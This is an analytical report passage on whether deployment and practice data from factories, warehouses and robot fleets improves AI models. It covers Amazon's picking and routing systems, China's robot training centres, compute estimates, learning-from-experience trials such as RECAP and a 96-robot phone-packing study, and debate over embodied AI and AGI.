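Cursor can turn programmers' reactions into a new version of its model in about five hours. Factories and warehouses usually take longer, because pictures, positions and motor readings don't by themselves show whether a job went well. Someone has to record the data, line up readings from different sensors, select the useful ones, label them with the right answer, fine-tune the model, test it and install the new version. A system that records data without retraining its model can still save a factory money, but it doesn't get better with use.

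### An inspection camera

On a production line, a camera photographs each part, and a vision model estimates the probability that the part is defective. The plant stores the picture with the part's serial number and the time, so it can later add the results of electrical tests, repairs and customer returns. Engineers keep the pictures of rejected parts, parts the model was unsure about, and a random sample of the parts it passed. Without the random sample, they would rarely find the defects the model missed.

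An inspector marks the defects in pictures of parts, and engineers fine-tune the model on the marked pictures. They test the new version on parts from later batches and run it alongside the old one before letting it reject anything. The improved model is small and specialized for a particular product under particular lighting.

Such a line produces plenty of pictures, but few show defects. If it makes 10,000 parts a day and one in 1,000 is defective, 90 days of production yield about 900 defective parts and 899,100 good ones. A model that passed every part would be right 99.9 percent of the time, so engineers have to measure missed defects and false alarms separately. As a factory gets better at making a product, it has fewer defects to learn from, so the data from an inspection line can get poorer with each round of deployment, rather than richer as Luong expects.

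### What the Guangdong case leaves out

Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection cut equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. The figures come from a speech by Eric Zhao, chief marketing officer of Huawei's wireless business, which Huawei summarised in *5G-A Powers All-Scenario IoT to Enable Intelligent Connections for All* (2025). Huawei sells the kind of 5G equipment that the factory's cameras use.

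Huawei's summary does not name the factory, the original repair rate or the period of the comparison. A 20 percent cut could mean going from 5 repairs per 100 machines to 4, or from 0.5 to 0.4. The summary also omits the price of the cameras, network and software, so readers can't tell whether the system saved more than it cost. It does not separate the effect of the AI from the effects of sharper cameras or other changes at the plant.

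A bigger gap is that Huawei says the factory built AI algorithms into its cameras but does not mention anyone retraining the model on the cameras' pictures. The case therefore supports only the first half of the physical loop, in which AI improves the factory. To test the second half, in which the pictures improve the AI, the factory could compare the original model with one retrained on those pictures, using a later batch of parts.

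### Parcels and warehouse traffic

Amazon has published more about how it uses its robots' records to improve its models. Its Robin arms use suction cups to lift parcels out of mixed piles and set them down one at a time for sorting. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fleet handled up to 6 million packages a day and had handled over 2 billion in total.

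For each parcel, software proposes several places to grip. A model trained on earlier picks estimates each grip's chance of success, and the arm tries the most promising one that won't cause a collision. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) describes this model as shallow, which let Amazon's engineers see which features of a pick mattered most.

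Labelling the data takes almost no work, because the arm either lifts the parcel or fails to. But Amazon learns only whether the grip the arm tried worked. If the arm always uses the grip the model rates highest, the records contain little about the alternatives, much as Cursor sees a user's reaction to only one of many possible answers.

A later Amazon model also adjusts the position of each proposed grip and chooses which suction cups to use. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, tested it on over 2 million picks in work cells resembling Robin's. The learned model failed 20 percent less often than a system that proposed picks by hand-written rules. At its 2023 peak, the Robin fleet handled over 2 million packages in eight hours. The test does not show how much each extra million picks improves the model.

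Routing needs a different model. In *DeepFleet* (2025), Amazon Robotics trained models to predict how hundreds of robots will move around a warehouse floor. The logs record each robot's position, heading and destination, and whether it is carrying anything. Nobody has to label this data, because the robot's next movement is the right answer, as the next word is for a language model.

Amazon tested four model designs on seven days of records from seven floors that it had left out of training. The best model overall had 97 million parameters and was trained on about 5 million robot-hours of data. In 60-second simulations, its estimate of the time robots lose to congestion was off by 3.4 percent. The largest model, with 900 million parameters, treated the floor as an image and was off by 187 percent. Amazon hopes to use the forecasts for routing and scheduling, but the paper does not measure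 whether they speed up deliveries.

Data was not scarce in this project. Amazon has hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots, and 200,000 of them would produce 5 million robot-hours in 25 hours of work. The engineers sized the models to fit the hardware they had, so computing power probably limited them more than data did.

### A robot arm

Most industrial arms follow a programmed path. A welding arm's log may contain the same movement a million times, which helps engineers predict when a motor will wear out but is of little use for training a model to handle new objects. *Embodied AI* (2026), by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, reports that Chinese factories installed more industrial robots in the last five years than the rest of the world combined, but that most of China's robots are fixed, single-purpose machines. They therefore produce less useful training data than their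 number suggests.

A robot arm that learns usually runs a vision-language-action model, and training often starts with people operating the arm remotely. The system records camera images, joint angles, grip force and the operator's commands. These arrive at different rates, so software has to synchronise them. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels five centimetres in a tenth of a second, so a timing error of that size could teach the model to close the gripper in the wrong place.

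Staff then cut out failed attempts and describe what the robot is doing in the rest. Fine-tuning teaches the model to predict the operator's movements from the pictures and the instruction. Engineers can do some testing in simulation, but eventually they have to test on a real arm, moving the objects and changing the lighting. A thousand one-minute trials take one arm about 17 hours. Once the robot is at work, the most useful new records are often those in which a person had to step in.

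### How much compute an update takes

The formula used for language models, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives a rough estimate of training compute, which can be converted to GPU time by assuming an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

| System | Model that improves | Training data | Compute for one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection camera | vision model, 100 million parameters | 100,000 pictures, used ten times | 25 minutes on one H100 |
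| Parcel picking | shallow model of pick success | earlier picks and their results | probably no AI chip |
| Warehouse routing | best *DeepFleet* model, 97 million parameters | 5 million robot-hours | 2,300 H100-hours |
| Robot arm | vision-language-action model, 3 billion parameters | 250 hours of demonstrations | 56 H100-hours |

The inputs are assumptions, except for the size and training data of the routing model. The estimates assume that each inspection picture takes 1,000 tokens, that a warehouse robot acts 1,000 times an hour and the model processes 1,150 items per action, and that the arm's recordings contain ten 500-token samples a second. Small jobs also tend to use chips inefficiently, so the real figures could be several times higher. Even so, DeepSeek V3's training run took over a thousand times as many chip-hours as the largest of these updates. Luong is right that limits on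 advanced chips do little to stop a factory from updating a specialised model.

### Data made for training only

Much of China's new robot data comes from centres that run robots only to produce recordings, so it is not deployment data. SigmaLive's *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job*, a Reuters investigation from August 2026, describes one such centre in the southern city of Liuzhou with more than 100 humanoids. A dozen trainers use headsets and handheld controllers to guide some of them through sorting crates, packaging noodles and making coffee.

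A larger centre in Beijing covers 10,000 square metres and has full-scale copies of 16 settings, including industrial, home and elderly-care scenes, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's Largest Humanoid Robot Training Center Opens in Beijing* (2025). Hou (2026), in *Domestic reboot*, counted nearly 200 human trainers there for 100 robots.

Some training falls between the two kinds. techbuzzchina, a newsletter on Chinese technology, described a visit to a car factory where the robot maker UBTech was training humanoids on the workshop floor. The parts and lighting there are real, but a robot in training may not yet be doing the job.

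The source of the data matters because robots at work are supposed to cover the cost of collecting it. They produce records as a by-product of useful work, and more sales bring more records. A training centre has to pay for every hour of recording, and anyone with enough money can build one. Its staff also decide in advance what the robots will practise, so the recordings may miss problems that come up at work.

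Counts of these centres vary. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* reported at least 30 at the end of 2025. In August 2026, The Economist's *China is spending big on training thousands of expensive but dim humanoid robots* cited a figure of 53 from the consulting firm Interact Analysis. Yicai Global's *China Has Over 70 Embodied AI Training Centers, Report Says* (2026) reports more than 70 by the end of June, with another 46 planned or under construction. That count comes from a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and two robotics organisations. In it, 86 percent of the centres have facilities for manufacturing tasks. The sources probably differ over what qualifies as a centre.

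Around four-fifths of the centres have state backing, according to The Economist. Local governments often buy the robots and sell the data back to the companies that make them. Corey Chan of the bank HSBC estimates that this kind of training costs 500 to 700 yuan an hour. Three staff members at the Liuzhou centre told Reuters that it had no clear path to profit because it is expensive to run and its data sells for little.

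Recording people without a robot is much cheaper. The Standard found companies paying workers about 20 yuan an hour to wear sensors while doing ordinary tasks. The online retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours over two years from 100,000 of its staff and 500,000 other people, an average of about 17 hours each. According to The Economist, such recordings are far less useful than robot data because human and robot limbs move differently. Someone also has to label the movements.

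### What 100 robots can record in a year

Suppose a centre has 100 robots that work eight hours a day for 250 days, and half of what they record is usable:

100 × 8 × 250 × 0.5 = 100,000 usable hours a year

Reports from actual centres suggest this is optimistic. At the Wuhan centre, The Economist found that a robot making coffee for eight hours produced only three hours of useful data. In Liuzhou, an experienced trainer gets about one usable movement in 50 attempts, and a novice gets one in 300.

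| Assumption | Usable hours a year |
|---|---|
| 100 robots, half of the time usable | 100,000 |
| 100 robots, three hours in eight usable | 75,000 |
| 12 trainers with one robot each, three hours in eight usable | 9,000 |
| 100 robots, one attempt in 50 usable | 4,000 |

The last row assumes that usable and unusable attempts take equally long. A teleoperated robot records nothing without an operator, so the number of robots can mislead about how much data a centre produces, as the row with 12 trainers shows. Beijing's centre has enough trainers for two shifts, but a centre staffed like Liuzhou's would leave most of its robots idle.

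techbuzzchina reports that each task takes 200 to 300 hours of demonstration, including movements that turn out to be unusable. The 200,000 hours recorded in the example would therefore cover between about 670 and 1,000 tasks. That may be fewer than it sounds, because a robot that has learned a task at one workstation can fail when the object, camera angle or lighting changes.

The Economist cites an estimate that up to 70 percent of the humanoids China made in the first half of 2026, or about 13,000 machines, went to training centres. If all of them worked full time and three hours in eight yielded usable data, they would produce almost 10 million hours of it a year. Analyst Poe Zhao told Reuters that the sector had about 500,000 hours of high-quality data. Many of the robots are new, so the amount of data may grow quickly. But the gap is large enough to suggest that many robots stand idle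 or record data that developers don't want.

Zhao also cited industry estimates that robots need 100 million hours of data to achieve true physical intelligence. At Chan's rates, that much data would cost 50 billion to 70 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion to $10 billion). OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, so a rich American company could afford a similar programme, though American wages would raise the price. But the 100 million figure is a guess, and nobody has shown that a robot trained on that much data would be generally capable.

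Training on this much data would again require many chips. Under the assumptions used for the robot arm, one pass over 100 million hours would take a 3-billion-parameter model about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times DeepSeek V3's training run. The Economist expects capable humanoids to need models with hundreds of billions of parameters. If 300 billion were active for every token, the run would take 3 × 10²⁷ operations, about six times Luong's figure for xAI's Grok 4. Developers could greatly reduce this by dropping nearly identical frames. Still, within the physical loop, developing general-purpose robots is much more exposed to export controls than inspecting products.

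The robots also depend on American chips. MERICS notes that UBTech, Unitree and other leading Chinese makers use Nvidia's Jetson modules to run models on board. Export controls have not focused on these modules so far.

### How much work humanoids do

Sales figures are a poor guide to how much deployment data humanoids produce. Analyst Georg Stieler estimates that 50 to 70 percent of this year's humanoids could end up in data factories, according to eWeek's *World Robot Conference Puts China's Humanoids to the Factory Test* (2026). Public bodies in China spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier. Ordinary industrial robots are also far more common than humanoids. China made 556,000 of them in 2025, compared with 12,800 humanoids, according to MERICS.

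The best factory results come from the companies that make the robots. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that, for one type of product and fabric, machines from the sewing-technology firm Aitu separate pieces of fabric correctly 97 percent of the time. At that rate, a robot that separates 2,000 pieces in a shift would fail about 60 times. On a line for seat-belt parts, the G2 robot reduced the time for a hole-tapping job from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9. In another trial, the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. Such reliability is good for the customer, but thousands of nearly identical successes add little to a training set.

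Elsewhere the robots do worse. A staff member at Liuzhou told Reuters that the humanoids do simple tasks at 20 percent of a person's speed or output, though they might catch up in two or three years. UBTech's founder has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people. The carmaker Geely tested UBTech's robots at its Ningbo plant, but robotic arms and automated vehicles still do all the key work on the assembly line. Humanoids have to beat these cheaper machines as well as human workers.

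Pharmacies may be a better source of deployment data. Galbot is putting wheeled robots into pharmacies in more than two dozen Chinese cities, where they pick items for real orders from a stock of 5,000 to 6,000 products. The company says the robots take about a minute per item and succeed over 95 percent of the time, and that most failures are bad grasps. At that rate, a robot that picked 300 items a day would produce up to 15 failures to learn from, across a wide range of packages.

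### Why the data is hard to combine

A developer can train only on the records it can obtain and use, which limits the national advantage Luong sees in China's factories, sensors and robots. One obstacle is that robots have different bodies. A recording from an arm with a two-finger gripper doesn't show how to move the other three fingers of a five-fingered hand, and cameras in different places produce different views of the same task. MERICS reports that a lack of standard hardware and software also makes datasets difficult to share. China's industry ministry has set up a committee to write standards for humanoids. Common file formats would help, but robots with different bodies would still move differently.

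Companies also have good reasons to keep their records private. Pictures from a production line can reveal a customer's designs, the share of faulty products and how the factory works. A manufacturer that gave them to its inspection supplier might be improving a system that its competitors also buy. Some robot makers, such as AgiBot and Fourier, have released open datasets. These can help other Chinese developers, but American developers can use them too.

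Chinese law also restricts the sharing of personal data, and footage from a factory or shop may show workers and customers. Limits on sending data abroad make Chinese industrial records harder for American labs to get, and could prevent a multinational from combining data from its Chinese plants with data from its other factories.

### What Chinese policy can change

Beijing has tried to give companies a reason to organise and trade their data. In 2023, the finance ministry issued accounting standards that let them record qualifying data as an intangible asset or as inventory. To do this, a company has to work out what data it holds and what it is worth, which also makes the data easier to sell. But a valuation doesn't make a dataset suitable for training, and data may be worth more to a company if nobody else has it. In March 2025, the government also opened a national platform for registering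 public data, but this doesn't directly address records inside private factories.

China's State Council launched the AI+ Initiative in August 2025, setting targets for using AI in industry, science and public services. A related plan for manufacturing aims to double the number of robots per worker by 2030. Where these policies put AI into workplaces, they increase the deployment data available to collect, but they don't ensure that anyone retrains a model on it.

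A programme from 2026 comes closer to what the physical loop needs. Tian reports in *China fast tracks humanoid robots and embodied AI into industry* that the programme requires local governments and state-owned companies to test and deploy humanoids in 2026. Ten provinces must each find at least 20 sites for training robots in real settings. According to Xinhua, the government wants the capacity to deploy robots on the scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026, though the number actually in use may be lower.

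Regional centres are also trying to bring data and customers together. In Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026), the founder of a Hangzhou robot firm says that training data for a single application used to cost a company tens of millions of yuan. A state-backed base in the city now gives firms shared access to what they need. If several firms can reuse the same recordings, each spends less, which may help small developers more than the accounting rules do.

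### Amazon's fleet and China's

Fortune (2026) describes China as ahead in robot hardware and in collecting training data, and the United States as ahead by some measures in the AI that controls the robots. This is probably right for humanoids, but the comparison looks different for robots that already do paid work.

If a centre with 100 robots collects 75,000 usable hours of data a year and each movement takes ten seconds, it records 27 million movements a year. Amazon's Robin arms handled that many packages in four and a half days at their 2023 peak. The centre's data is more varied, because Robin mostly lifts parcels with suction cups. But Amazon's records cost little extra to make, and most need no human labeller. Amazon also owns the records and controls both the robots and the software, so it avoids most of the problems that make Chinese data hard to combine.

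Other American companies have found cheaper substitutes for training centres. The Economist reports that Tesla is said to be training its Optimus humanoids in its own warehouses, and that several firms pay workers in poorer countries to wear recording equipment on the job. In July 2026, the Trump administration banned imports of new Chinese humanoids. The ban denies American developers some of the cheapest hardware and cuts Chinese makers off from data that future American customers might have shared.

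The number of similar robots that one developer can record and update matters more for training a model than the total number of robots in a country. Amazon has hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots. UBTech, one of China's leading humanoid makers, shipped 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025.

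## Judging trials of robots that learn from their own work

Records from a large robot fleet are valuable only if training on them makes the robots better at their work. Between November 2025 and October 2026, researchers published four trials of this idea with vision-language-action models on real robots. The robots improved in all four, but on tasks that people had already taught them.

### Demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts

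A robot can learn from three kinds of records. The simplest is a demonstration, in which a person steers the robot through the task. Imitation learning trains the model to copy the person's movements, but it works poorly on long tasks because errors add up. A robot that gets each of ten steps right 95 percent of the time finishes the whole task only about 60 percent of the time. A small error can also leave the robot in a situation that no demonstration covers.

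Human corrections cover those situations. In a method called HG-DAgger, an operator watches the robot work and takes over when it is about to fail, and the model then learns to imitate what the operator did. But someone has to keep watching, and Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, add that even experts correct robots inconsistently and can do little to make them faster.

The robot's own attempts need no operator at the controls, only a label for success or failure. Imitation learning can copy only the successes, while reinforcement learning can also use the failures because it estimates which actions made success more likely.

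Amin and colleagues work at Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, and their method is called RECAP. It trains a second model to look at the camera images and estimate how many time steps remain until the task is done. The value V is minus that number, and situations that lead to failure get a very low value. The advantage of what the robot did over the next N steps is

A = V(after N steps) − V(now) − N

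Suppose the robot is estimated to need 100 more steps, and 30 steps later the estimate is 50. The advantage is −50 + 100 − 30 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of expectations. If the later estimate were 90, the advantage would be −20.

RECAP marks each action as positive if its advantage (how much better it turned out than expected) exceeds a threshold, and as negative otherwise. Human corrections always count as positive. RECAP then trains the robot's model on all the actions, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot is working, the model always receives the positive mark, so it favours the kind of action that was marked positive in training.

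### One round of the loop

*Physical AI*, a long survey from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, writes the loop as a set of equations. Without the simulator that the original also updates, *Physical AI* (2026) gives these steps for round k:

1. Deploy and collect: Bₖ = Collect(πₖ, planₖ)
2. Select: Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ Select(Bₖ)
3. Update: π′ = Train(Dₖ₊₁)
4. Test: πₖ₊₁ = π′ if it beats πₖ on the test set E, and πₖ otherwise

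Here πₖ is the model the robots are using, Bₖ is the new batch of records, Dₖ is all the training data so far, and E is a set of tests under conditions that never appear in training.

The survey's example is a fleet of robots that open drawers. The robots upload every operator takeover and every pull that needed unusual force, but only a sample of routine successes. Engineers retrain the model using the takeovers as demonstrations of how to recover. They then compare the new version with the old one on drawers left out of training, both at the site where the robots had trouble and elsewhere. They need to replace the test drawers from time to time, because if they choose among many versions using the same test, they will gradually favor models that happen to do well on those drawers.

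### Four trials

RECAP collects a batch of attempts, retrains the model and repeats. The system in *SOP* (2026) instead streams records from several robots to a central computer while they work, and sends improved models back. It can train with either HG-DAgger or RECAP. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a new reinforcement learning method to this kind of system. The largest trial, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), used 96 robots and stopped collecting human corrections once the robots had basic competence.

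| Trial | Robots | Tasks | New experience | Result | Human help during practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | 4 for the laundry test | folding laundry, assembling boxes, making espresso | 600 attempts at T-shirts and shorts, 1,920 at boxes | 50% more garments an hour, twice as many boxes | labels, resets, corrections for boxes |
| *SOP* | 1 to 4 | folding, assembling boxes, restocking groceries | up to about 3 hours | 80% success after 72 minutes with four robots, 174 with one | corrections |
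| Wang and colleagues | 16 | four restocking tasks, tea, juice, cocktails, packing shoes | 4 hours, about 60 robot-hours | average score from 0.88 to 0.95 | labels, corrections |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | 96 | packing a phone and its accessories | one working day, about 660 robot-hours | success from 79.2% to 98.3% | labels, resets |

Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with the same model trained only on demonstrations of each task. On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding a wide range of clothes, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. On the box task, output fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second, so a team that stopped after one round would have concluded that practice reduced output.

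RECAP also came closest to real use. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, another folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours, and a factory used the boxes for packaging.

The *SOP* results measure how much time extra robots save. The abstract describes the scaling as near-linear, but the times reported in *Physical AI* fall well short of that. Four robots reached 80 percent success 2.4 times as fast as one, but used 288 robot-minutes instead of 174. That may still be worthwhile for a company that needs results quickly.

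### Sixteen robots and eight tasks

Wang and colleagues trained one model for all eight tasks on dual-arm robots from the Chinese company AgiBot. Before practice began, they had 652.5 hours of recordings. In about 525 of those hours, people demonstrated the tasks or deliberately explored ways to fail. The rest came from earlier versions of the model.

Imitating the demonstrations gave an average score of 0.76. Reinforcement learning on all the recordings raised it to 0.88, and four hours of practice raised it to 0.95. Practice helped mainly with the long tasks, such as making tea, where the average rose from 0.79 to 0.91. Restocking was already at 0.97 and rose to 0.99.

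The scores for the long tasks give partial credit, so they are not completion rates. Each step earns 1 point for a clean success, 0.5 for a flawed success or one that took a second try, and 0 for a failure. If each step of an eight-step task succeeded 91 percent of the time, the robot would complete the whole task only 47 percent of the time. The true completion rate is probably higher, since some of the lost points came from steps the robot completed.

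HG-DAgger reached 0.85 with about the same amount of new robot time as the new method, and RECAP reached 0.85 with about twice as much. But neither trained on the recorded failures and explorations in the original 652.5 hours, so the new method's lead partly reflects extra data. The rise from 0.88 to 0.95 is a better measure of what practice added, though still an imperfect one, because the practised model also had more training.

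In a test of the system, a finished attempt typically reached the central computer in 41 seconds, and a new model reached the robots in 38 seconds. Collecting the attempts took much longer, because 16 robots needed eight hours to make 1,604 of them. At its 2025 volume, Cursor's Tab model handled 1,604 requests in about a third of a second.

### Ninety-six robots packing phones

The phone-packing task has ten steps, including putting a charger, a cable and a phone in their compartments and closing the lid. It was one of five tasks in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, which used a newer AgiBot robot. The researchers tested each model 120 times on two robots that had not contributed training data, and published separate results for each stage of training.

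| Task | Robots practising | After demonstrations | After corrections | After own attempts | People steering the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

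On average, corrections added 45 percentage points to the success rate. The robots' own attempts added another 16, which removed 86 percent of the remaining failures. The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks because the operators were steering a robot remotely, which is much harder than packing a phone by hand. Their individual success rates when packing phones remotely ranged from 25 to 95 percent.

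The method copies only successful attempts and uses the failures to decide which parts of them to copy. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the end. It searches the successful attempts for the ten most similar moments and adds a second on either side of each. If a robot knocks the lid over, for example, the model gets more practice on recordings in which another robot placed it properly. Each second-long piece of a successful recording has a weight that sets how often it appears in training:

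new weight = 0.88 × old weight + overlap with the retrieved moments

Repeated failures at one step therefore keep the weight of the relevant successes high, and the weight fades once the failures stop.

With 16 robots, this selection step raised success in packing phones from 79.2 percent to 86.7 percent. When the researchers turned it off and trained on all the successful recordings equally, success fell to 64.2 percent. A company that feeds all its robots' successful records back into the model without this step could therefore make the robots perform worse.

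The 96-robot run used at most 48 Nvidia A800s, which do arithmetic about a third as fast as H100s, for about eight hours. That is roughly 120 H100-hours, including the compute used to control the robots. Export controls would do little to prevent a training run of that size. But the starting models came from the United States. The phone-packing robots used Physical Intelligence's π0, and Wang and colleagues used its successor, π0.5.

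### What happens with far more data

New practice in these trials ranged from a few robot-hours to several hundred. Studies of pretraining, which gives a robot model its general abilities, use far more data but often measure something other than success. *Physical AI* summarises several of these studies.

| What the researchers varied | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data, up to more than 270,000 hours of robots handling objects | error in predicting movements | falls steadily as data grows, if the model is large enough |
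| Amount of driving data, up to 500,000 hours, with model size and compute | prediction error and driving performance | both improve |
| Number of places and objects in demonstrations of one task | success in new places with new objects | rises with variety, while extra demonstrations in the same places stop helping |
| Whether the model had pretrained on many other tasks | success on a task after fine-tuning | needs a third to a fifth as much data for that task |

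Generalist AI, an American company, used the 270,000 hours to train its GEN-0 models in 2025. Prediction error fell as a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by about the same percentage. Models with about a billion parameters stopped improving, while those with seven billion or more continued. This is good evidence that large robot models can learn from a lot of data. But Generalist measured the errors on its own tasks, and lower prediction error does not reliably mean a better robot. In one earlier study, the version of a model with the lowest error succeeded at the actual task significantly less often than the best version.

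The study of places and objects is better evidence about success, although each model learned only one task. In an afternoon, four people with handheld grippers collected enough varied examples to train robots for two tasks. The robots succeeded about 90 percent of the time in new places and with unfamiliar objects. Variety helped more than volume, which weakens the argument that China's many factories give it an advantage, because a thousand similar production lines may produce many records but little variety.

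In blind tests, where evaluators did not know which model they were scoring, Toyota's research institute found that a robot model pretrained on many tasks needs less data to learn a new one. The pretrained model gave mixed results when it was not fine-tuned on the new task, so a factory introducing a new product would still need some demonstrations of the new job.

Precise work may also reach a limit that more data cannot overcome. In a simulation study, the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate followed the formula

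log(demonstrations) = m / (P − c) + n

where P is the error the task allows, c is the finest precision the system can achieve, and m and n are constants fitted to the results. As P approaches c, the number of demonstrations grows without limit. A better expert or an extra camera on the robot's wrist lowers c, and for some assembly jobs that could help more than thousands of additional recordings.

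### A checklist for judging a trial

These questions help show what a reported improvement means:

1. **What was new in the test?** Success on a different robot of the same model is the easiest result to get. Success with new objects, in a new place or on a new task shows progressively more. The phone-packing models faced new robots but the same task. Wang and colleagues varied objects, shelves and instructions, but tested the eight tasks they had trained on.

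2. **Did the alternatives get the same data and compute?** On packing phones, the 96-robot method beat a version of RECAP by 98.3 to 75 percent. But RECAP had 458 newly collected attempts and ran for a single round, while the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts. The result therefore says little about which method is better. A fair test would also spend the same budget on more demonstrations or corrections, and would retest the old model under the same conditions as the new one.

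3. **How much human work did it take?** The count should include labels, resets and supervision as well as corrections. In RECAP's box trial, people stepped in during 360 of the 960 attempts in each round. The phone-packing robots needed no corrections at this stage, but they finished 24 attempts a minute between them, and someone had to label each one and reset the scene. Only about 65 of the 96 were moving at any time. Labelling is much easier for tasks like Amazon's parcel picking.

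4. **How much good work does the robot do per hour?** A robot can raise its success rate by working slowly. RECAP's measure, successful tasks per hour, avoids this problem. In the phone-packing run, each robot made about 15 attempts an hour. A buyer would also want the total cost per correctly packed phone, including the people who help.

5. **Do the gains continue as data grows?** A single before-and-after comparison can't answer this. The trial needs several amounts of data and enough tests to tell the results apart.

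The phone-packing trial is unusually informative on the last question because the researchers repeated it with different numbers of robots, each practising for the same length of time. The starting model failed 25 of 120 tests.

| Robots practising | Success | Failures in 120 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8% | 59 |
| 8 | 70.8% | 35 |
| 16 | 86.7% | 16 |
| 32 | 92.5% | 9 |
| 64 | 95.0% | 6 |
| 96 | 98.3% | 2 |

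Failures fell roughly in proportion to fleet size. With only four or eight robots, practice made the model worse, perhaps because there were too few varied successes to learn from. This supports the view that larger fleets learn better, but tens of robots were enough to be useful here, and many companies could afford that many. The difference between 64 and 96 robots is too small to be certain of with 120 tests. Data may not account for the whole improvement, because larger fleets also had more training compute, with one training process for every four robots.

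### From a day of practice to months of work

The trials confirm that the second half of Luong's physical loop can work. Robots' own records can quickly improve the model that controls them, using little compute. But most of the records were not deployment data in the strict sense, because the robots were practising, as they would at a training centre, rather than packing phones for paying customers. After each attempt, an operator reset the scene so the robot could try again.

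None of the trials lasted long enough to show how the loop would perform in a factory over months. At 15 attempts an hour, a robot that succeeds 98.3 percent of the time would fail about twice in an eight-hour shift. A fleet of 96 would fail nearly 200 times, and someone would have to deal with each failure. The trial also recorded 30 faults, such as lost network connections and dead batteries, or about one for every 22 hours a robot ran. These took up only 1.3 percent of the robots' time because the software kept the rest of the fleet working. Wear could be harder to manage, since it gradually changes how a robot responds to the same command.

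A factory would also have to test each new version of the model before using it, as Cursor does, because a bad update could stop production. In the trials by Wang and colleagues and with the 96 robots, the robots received new versions every 50 or 500 training steps, and the researchers tested the finished model.

Products also change. The phone-packing model learned to pack one box with one arrangement of parts, and that alone took 978 successful attempts in which people controlled the robot more than half the time. If a new phone took as much effort, practice would improve only the job being practiced, and the company would have to keep paying people to teach each new one. The loop would be much more valuable if months of packing one phone made the next easier to learn, but none of these trials tested that.

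## Testing whether industrial data helps general models

Practice made the robots in the fleet trials better at the jobs they were practising. To bring Chinese labs closer to the frontier, physical data would have to improve a general model at mathematics, code and the other skills that determine the measured lag, which is harder. The improvement would also have to be large. If training compute grows 5× a year and methods improve 10× a year, shortening the lag by one month requires a gain equal to that from 39 percent more compute.

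### The argument for learning through a body

Many prominent Chinese scientists expect physical interaction to be essential for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across all kinds of mental work. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects their statements for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University argues that people learn and make decisions by interacting with the world as well as by thinking. The roboticists Lu Cewu and Wang He call the lack of such interaction in large models a bottleneck on the way to AGI. Alibaba's chief executive predicts that models will learn continuously from real-world feedback until they surpass humans.

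The reasoning is that language models learn from written accounts of the world, which are incomplete and sometimes wrong. If a robot misjudges the weight of a box, trying to lift the box reveals the error. The robot can also produce new data for as long as it works and pass what it learns to other robots.

This case is stronger because public text may run out. Luong cites Weinan E, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who argued in September 2025 that progress will depend less on building larger models and more on finding good, varied data. Chinese labs have another reason to look beyond the web, because censors keep deleting Chinese pages and some foreign data providers block Chinese users. According to China's National Data Administration, Chinese-language material makes up 60 to 80 percent of the training data for most domestic models.

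So far, though, Chinese labs have kept finding more to train on. DeepSeek used three times as many tokens for V4.1 Flash as for V3, which came out 21 months earlier. Some of the increase may come from repeating text or using machine-written text, but both are ways to cope with a shortage without industrial data.

Support for the embodied route also comes more from universities and government than from the labs near the frontier. Hannas and colleagues counted Chinese papers on embodied AI and found only one company, China Unicom, among the 25 institutions that published the most. Companies publish less than universities, so the count is weak evidence of what Moonshot or DeepSeek believes. Hannas and colleagues caution that embodiment will not automatically lead to AGI and may only produce more useful robots. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, say that leadership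 in embodied AI could "in theory" put China ahead in the race to AGI.

Some supporters of other routes to AGI don't think it needs huge amounts of data. Zhu Songchun runs BIGAI, a Beijing institute that pursues what CSET describes as "small data, big task" research. In a January 2025 speech, which CSET translated as *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Zhu argued against concentrating on language models that need vast data and compute. If Zhu is right, having the most factories to collect data from is not much of an advantage.

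The definition of general intelligence matters too. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), which Zhu co-authored, proposes testing AGI through physical and social interaction in changing environments. A Chinese system could make rapid progress on such a test without any change in its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### A robot that reads book spines

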